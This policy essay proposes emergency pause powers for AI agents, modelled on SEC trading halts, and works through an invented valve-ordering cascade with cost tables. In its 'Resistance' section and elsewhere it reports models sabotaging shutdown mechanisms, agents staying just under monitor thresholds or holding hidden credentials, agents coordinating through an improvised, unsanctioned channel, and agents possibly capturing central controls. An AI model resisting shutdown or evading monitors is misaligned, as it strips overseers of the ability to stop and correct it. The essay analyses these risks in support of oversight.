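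*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, starts with an example closer to present conditions. One seller in a market cuts its price slightly, and a large number of shoppers' agents switch to it at once. The seller responds by raising its price, and all the agents move to the next seller, which does the same. Every agent is working as intended, but together they make the market unstable.

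One remedy is a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction. If a round of switching takes two seconds, 1,800 rounds fit into an hour. A ten-minute delay cuts that to about six, and people can step in after the first or second. But a delay can backfire if agents can't see pending orders, because they may keep ordering to meet a need that those orders will soon fill. Pending transactions should therefore be visible to them.

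The other remedy is to monitor the whole population of agents and slow or pause them when too many act alike. Each company sees only its own agents, so companies would have to share data with the monitor. The operator of a shared marketplace can require them to do so. Reid and colleagues write that on the open internet, "no single operator can halt the cascade alone". No standards body has brought operators together to arrange a joint halt, and it is unclear whether an operator that triggered one would be legally protected from claims by the businesses it interrupted.

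Perez would fill that gap with law, requiring companies that control the model, the tools or the servers to keep a working means of stopping agents. An agency could order companies to "interrupt specified agentic activity" when necessary to prevent serious, imminent harm. These orders could go to computing providers, companies that host models, and operators of the gateways that carry agents' requests. The companies would have to agree on an interruption plan before deploying an agent, because stopping it may require several of them to act in the right order.

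They might cooperate voluntarily, as antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers did against the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in November 2008. But a participant recalled that this coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

The second layer of Perez's proposal is for cases where a stop fails or comes too late. Equipment controlled by an agent would have a manual stop that anyone could use. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to keep a minimum service running without their agents. The law could also delay irreversible actions, for example by holding a transfer before it settles or keeping deleted files recoverable. The agency would need a way to work without the systems it might have to stop.

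### When could the authority act?

The emergencies in Section 12(k) concern prices, clearing and the securities industry, so they would not include an agent deleting another company's records. Perez's test of serious and imminent harm is broad enough but leaves a lot to judgement. Lawmakers could narrow the test by listing signs that people can check, such as agents entering systems without permission, continuing after their owner has withdrawn their authority, or committing money without approval.

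The definition should include threats, as the SEC's does, because agents can do a lot of damage while officials wait for proof of harm. It should normally exclude problems that one company can end by stopping its own agents, unless the company refuses.

The exchange, which has the most direct access to the facts, usually halts a stock first, while the regulator has a broader power to halt trading but acts more slowly. For agents, a marketplace operator or model host could take the exchange's role. It would have a similar conflict of interest, since it earns money from the activity it would be stopping. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want several independent bodies of trained overseers with the authority to intervene. They say some automated safety systems may also need permission to stop agents, because such systems can react faster than people.

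The broader power should probably belong to one agency, so that companies know whose orders to obey. That agency would need a working contact at every important infrastructure company and a way to confirm that each had stopped the activity.

Before closing the whole market, the SEC must consult other authorities unless this is impracticable. An agency about to pause AI agents would learn more from those who depend on them, such as a hospital whose agents order its medicines, but it would rarely have time to ask during an emergency. Most of that consultation could happen in advance if each essential service had to state in an interruption plan what must keep running.

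### How much should stop, and for how long?

The SEC can suspend one stock without touching the others because every stock has a ticker symbol. An agency would need to be just as precise with AI agents. It might suspend one agent's credentials, block one kind of action (such as purchases above $10,000), or close one marketplace to agents. Switching off a model is much less precise, since thousands of unrelated customers may use it, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026.

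Officials also need to settle exceptions in advance. If they wait until the emergency to decide which activity is "non-essential", every company will say its own agents are essential.

The SEC's limit of ten business days would be far too long for agents that pay salaries or order medicines. A first order lasting a few hours, or at most a day, would put pressure on the agency to find the cause quickly. Perez would have an order expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was still necessary. This is looser than the rule in *SEC v. Sloan*, because the agency could renew an order by showing only that the same danger continued. That seems reasonable for AI agents, since a dangerous one may stay dangerous until someone repairs it, but somebody outside the agency should have to approve the renewal.

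### Review and a safe restart

A court reviewing an SEC emergency order looks at the information the commissioners had when they issued it. The same rule would suit a pause on AI agents, provided the information survives and no agent has changed it. Tomašev and colleagues propose a log that accepts only additions and links each entry cryptographically to the one before, so that tampering can be detected. Reid and colleagues suggest that each company sign the record of what its agents did. They note that a signature proves only that the company vouched for the record, not that the action happened.

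The developer usually knows the most about a model and profits from keeping it running, so Perez wants outside evaluators to have a legal right to inspect models and safety tests and to dispute the findings. A company stopped by mistake would also need access to the evidence and a quick decision from someone other than the agency, neither of which Nano Magic got when it petitioned the SEC.

Agents have no equivalent of the auction that reopens a stock, so someone has to check what each agent was doing when it stopped. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, then corrects the limit to $10,000 during the negotiation. The agent, which checked its authority only at the beginning, agrees to a price above the new limit.

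An agent coming out of a pause could easily make the same mistake, because its spending limit, the prices and the available stock may all have changed. Before restarting, it should confirm its authority and refresh its data. Activity should also return gradually, or every delayed order could go through in the first second. Perez would have the pause order state the conditions for resuming and who may certify that they are met.

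### Where the comparison breaks down

**AI agents have no equivalent of a primary listing market, whose halts bind every other venue.** It is also hard to tell who owns them. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

An authority could pause agents without finding every one if it can control something they need. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks recognise that an agent made a purchase. In principle, a bank could refuse agents' purchases for an hour while its customers kept using their cards. This would not stop agents that send messages or change databases without buying anything, so the authority would have to stop those through their credentials or computing providers.

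**AI agents have no equivalent of a share price.** A share price combines many people's opinions into one number, while a count of transactions carries much less information. A sudden rise in transactions could come from a runaway loop or a popular sale. Some harm also builds up smoothly. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations that adopted pricing software. In markets with two or three competitors, margins rose by roughly 36 per cent although the programs had no way to communicate. A monitor designed to detect wild swings would probably have missed this.

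Agents might also learn where a fixed threshold is and stay just below it. Both groups of researchers therefore recommend hiding what triggers a pause, but this gives up the predictability that is a large advantage of circuit breakers. Secret limits can also be bad, as they were at NYSE Arca and the London Metal Exchange. A reasonable compromise is to publish what a pause does and how long it lasts, keep the exact thresholds secret, and let the regulator inspect them.

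**Unfinished work.** Trading in a stock can wait, but pausing an agent may leave a task half finished. Suppose a hospital's agent has cancelled an order with one drug supplier and is about to place it with another. Pausing the agent between the two steps would leave the hospital with no order. Perez compares agents with chemical plants, where operators have to shut down equipment in a set sequence because cutting the power could cause an explosion or a leak.

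To address part of this problem, Tomašev and colleagues propose tracking every task that an agent has passed to others. An authority could then let some tasks finish and reverse others. This takes longer than stopping everything at once, so the interruption plan would have to identify the tasks that are dangerous to leave half done.

Shares suspended in New York may still trade in Hong Kong, but the owner of a paused AI agent can move the agent itself by restarting its software on another company's servers or in another country. Tomašev and colleagues want international agreements so that misaligned agents have no "safe havens". Even without such agreements, an agent running abroad still needs banks, marketplaces and websites to accept it.

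Cancelling an agent's credentials is hard in a decentralised system because there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might check a credential that it is no longer valid. Designers can make credentials expire quickly, but this works badly for agents that run for months. Some researchers have proposed processors that stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator regularly renews their permission to run. Withholding renewal would stop agents wherever the processors were, but a fault in the renewal system could also stop a lot of harmless computing.

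**Resistance.** An AI agent may resist being paused, which a share cannot do. In experiments that Perez describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, and some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs to finish their task. In a different test, which used realistic and harmless situations, the rate of resistance to shutdown was about 16 per cent. Neither figure measures how often agents resist in ordinary use, but both are too high for an authority to rely on an instruction to stop.

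A model can act only through conventional software. If someone revokes the software's password or closes its account, the model loses that access, whatever it writes. The block fails if the agent has obtained other credentials that its owner doesn't know about.

Agents can also be too obedient. Perez describes one that deleted its files and gave its administrative rights to a stranger who had simply changed his display name to match the owner's. An authority's orders would need strong authentication, or criminals could use forged orders to shut down a competitor or a hospital.

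### A runaway order for valves

In this invented example, five large manufacturers use agents to keep a standard industrial valve in stock, and all five buy through the same online marketplace. At 2 p.m. a supplier's computer wrongly reports that half its valves are gone. Each agent orders extra valves in case of a shortage, which makes the remaining stock look even lower, so they all order more.

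By 2:10 the agents have placed $100,000 of unneeded orders, and the total then doubles every ten minutes. Suppliers accept the orders and plan to fill them from future production. Two of the five agents can also buy from suppliers' own websites, and they spend $10,000 a minute there whenever the marketplace pauses.

The automatic version pauses valve sales for 15 minutes whenever orders surge, and no person steps in before 4 p.m. Each time sales resume, the total doubles within ten minutes and sets off another pause. The second version has no automatic pause, so a regulator has to discover the problem and order a stop. The hybrid starts with the same automatic pause but also alerts a duty officer at the marketplace, who can extend the pause and call the regulator.

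| Time | Automatic pause | Regulator's order | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:20 | Sales pause. The computers detect a surge but not its cause | Nobody has noticed | Sales pause, and the duty officer gets an alert |
| 2:32 | Nobody is investigating | Nobody has noticed | The officer knows that five agents are reacting to one stock figure, and the supplier confirms it is wrong |
| 2:35 | Sales resume, and so does the loop | Nobody has noticed | The officer extends the pause |
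| 2:40 | The loop continues | Nobody has noticed | On the regulator's order, payment companies block the two agents' purchases elsewhere |
| 2:50 | A second pause is under way | One manufacturer sees its budget disappearing and calls the regulator | The supplier has corrected the figure |
| 3:00 | Sales resume again | The regulator asks the marketplace for data | Sales resume, with a cap on each agent's orders |
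| 3:30 | The loop continues after a third pause | The regulator knows which firms are involved but not why, and orders a stop to all agents' purchases of industrial parts | Trading is normal |
| 3:40 | A fourth pause is under way | Companies have carried out the order | Trading is normal |
| 4:00 | A fifth pause begins, and nobody knows the cause | Investigators are still looking for the cause | Trading is normal |
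| 4:40 | Beyond the period covered | The regulator finds the faulty figure and lifts the order | Trading is normal |

Suppose firms eventually lose a fifth of the value of each unneeded order. Suppose also that pausing valve sales would cost other buyers $2,000 a minute in delays, and that stopping all agents from buying industrial parts would cost $40,000 a minute.

| | Automatic pause, until 4 p.m. | Regulator's order | Hybrid |
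|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded orders | $7.7 million | $51.2 million | $400,000 |
| Loss on those orders | $1.54 million | $10.24 million | $80,000 |
| Cost of the pause | $120,000 | $2.4 million | $80,000 |
| Total cost | $1.66 million | $12.64 million | $160,000 |

The automatic pause saves a lot of money. Without it, unneeded orders would have reached about $205 million by 4 p.m., if the firms' credit had lasted that long. But the pause cannot correct the stock figure, so the loop keeps restarting. The regulator can reach the suppliers' websites as well as the marketplace, but it acts late and stops far too much because it doesn't yet know the cause.

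A clearance period, which Reid and colleagues suggest for agents' transactions, would help the slow regulator most. Suppose no order becomes final for 30 minutes. When the companies carry out the regulator's order at 3:40, only the $6.4 million of orders placed by 3:10 are final, and the firms can cancel the other $44.8 million. The total cost falls from $12.64 million to $3.68 million. When orders double every ten minutes, seven-eighths of them are less than 30 minutes old, so even a short delay protects most of the money.

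The alarm could also have been false. If a fire really had destroyed the valves, the hybrid's duty officer would have learned this at 2:32 and lifted the pause, at a cost of $24,000. The automatic pauses would have cost $120,000 by 4 p.m. if the rush had continued. A mistaken order from the regulator would have cost $2.4 million, although the regulator would have had more than an hour to hear about the fire.

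The hybrid does well here partly because orders surge visibly, the duty officer answers, and the supplier quickly admits its mistake. The block on payments at 2:40 also depends on a legal power and arrangements with payment companies that would have to exist beforehand. If the agents had instead been raising prices slowly, like the petrol stations' software, no alarm would have gone off and only the regulator could have acted.

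### The case for and against discretion

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a good argument for leaving officials some discretion. OpenAI's agents coordinated through a message board they had improvised in a shared store of software, which they were supposed to read but not change. Perez acknowledges that his list of six places to interrupt the agents should have included this channel. A rule written in June would probably have left it out too, but an official with a general power could have ordered OpenAI to close it.

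Some harms also come from a series of small steps that each look reasonable. Automatic monitors may detect some of these harms. In one study that Perez cites, a simple monitor caught about 95 per cent of violations, on average almost four steps before they happened. But someone still has to decide whether such a warning justifies stopping a company's business.

The argument against discretion is that officials may be wrong, or may want something other than safety. The SEC banned short sales in 2008 with little evidence that short sellers were causing the crisis, and two members of Congress later asked it to suspend stocks partly to send a signal about China. Power over AI infrastructure would be more tempting to misuse, because an order to one large computing provider could stop many companies at once. A government could use that power to punish a critic or protect a favoured firm. Tomašev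 and colleagues also warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture the central controls and turn them against everyone else.

Officials may also fail to use the power when they should. Airline pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if their approach is unstable, but Perez cites a finding that they do so in only about 3 per cent of such cases. Pilots are well trained, have clear authority and are in danger themselves. An official who must stop other people's profitable agents on uncertain evidence has more reasons to wait.

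An agency could deal with this hesitation by pausing by default when in doubt, as OpenAI now does with its own systems. That would cause more needless pauses, so it suits only short, narrow pauses.
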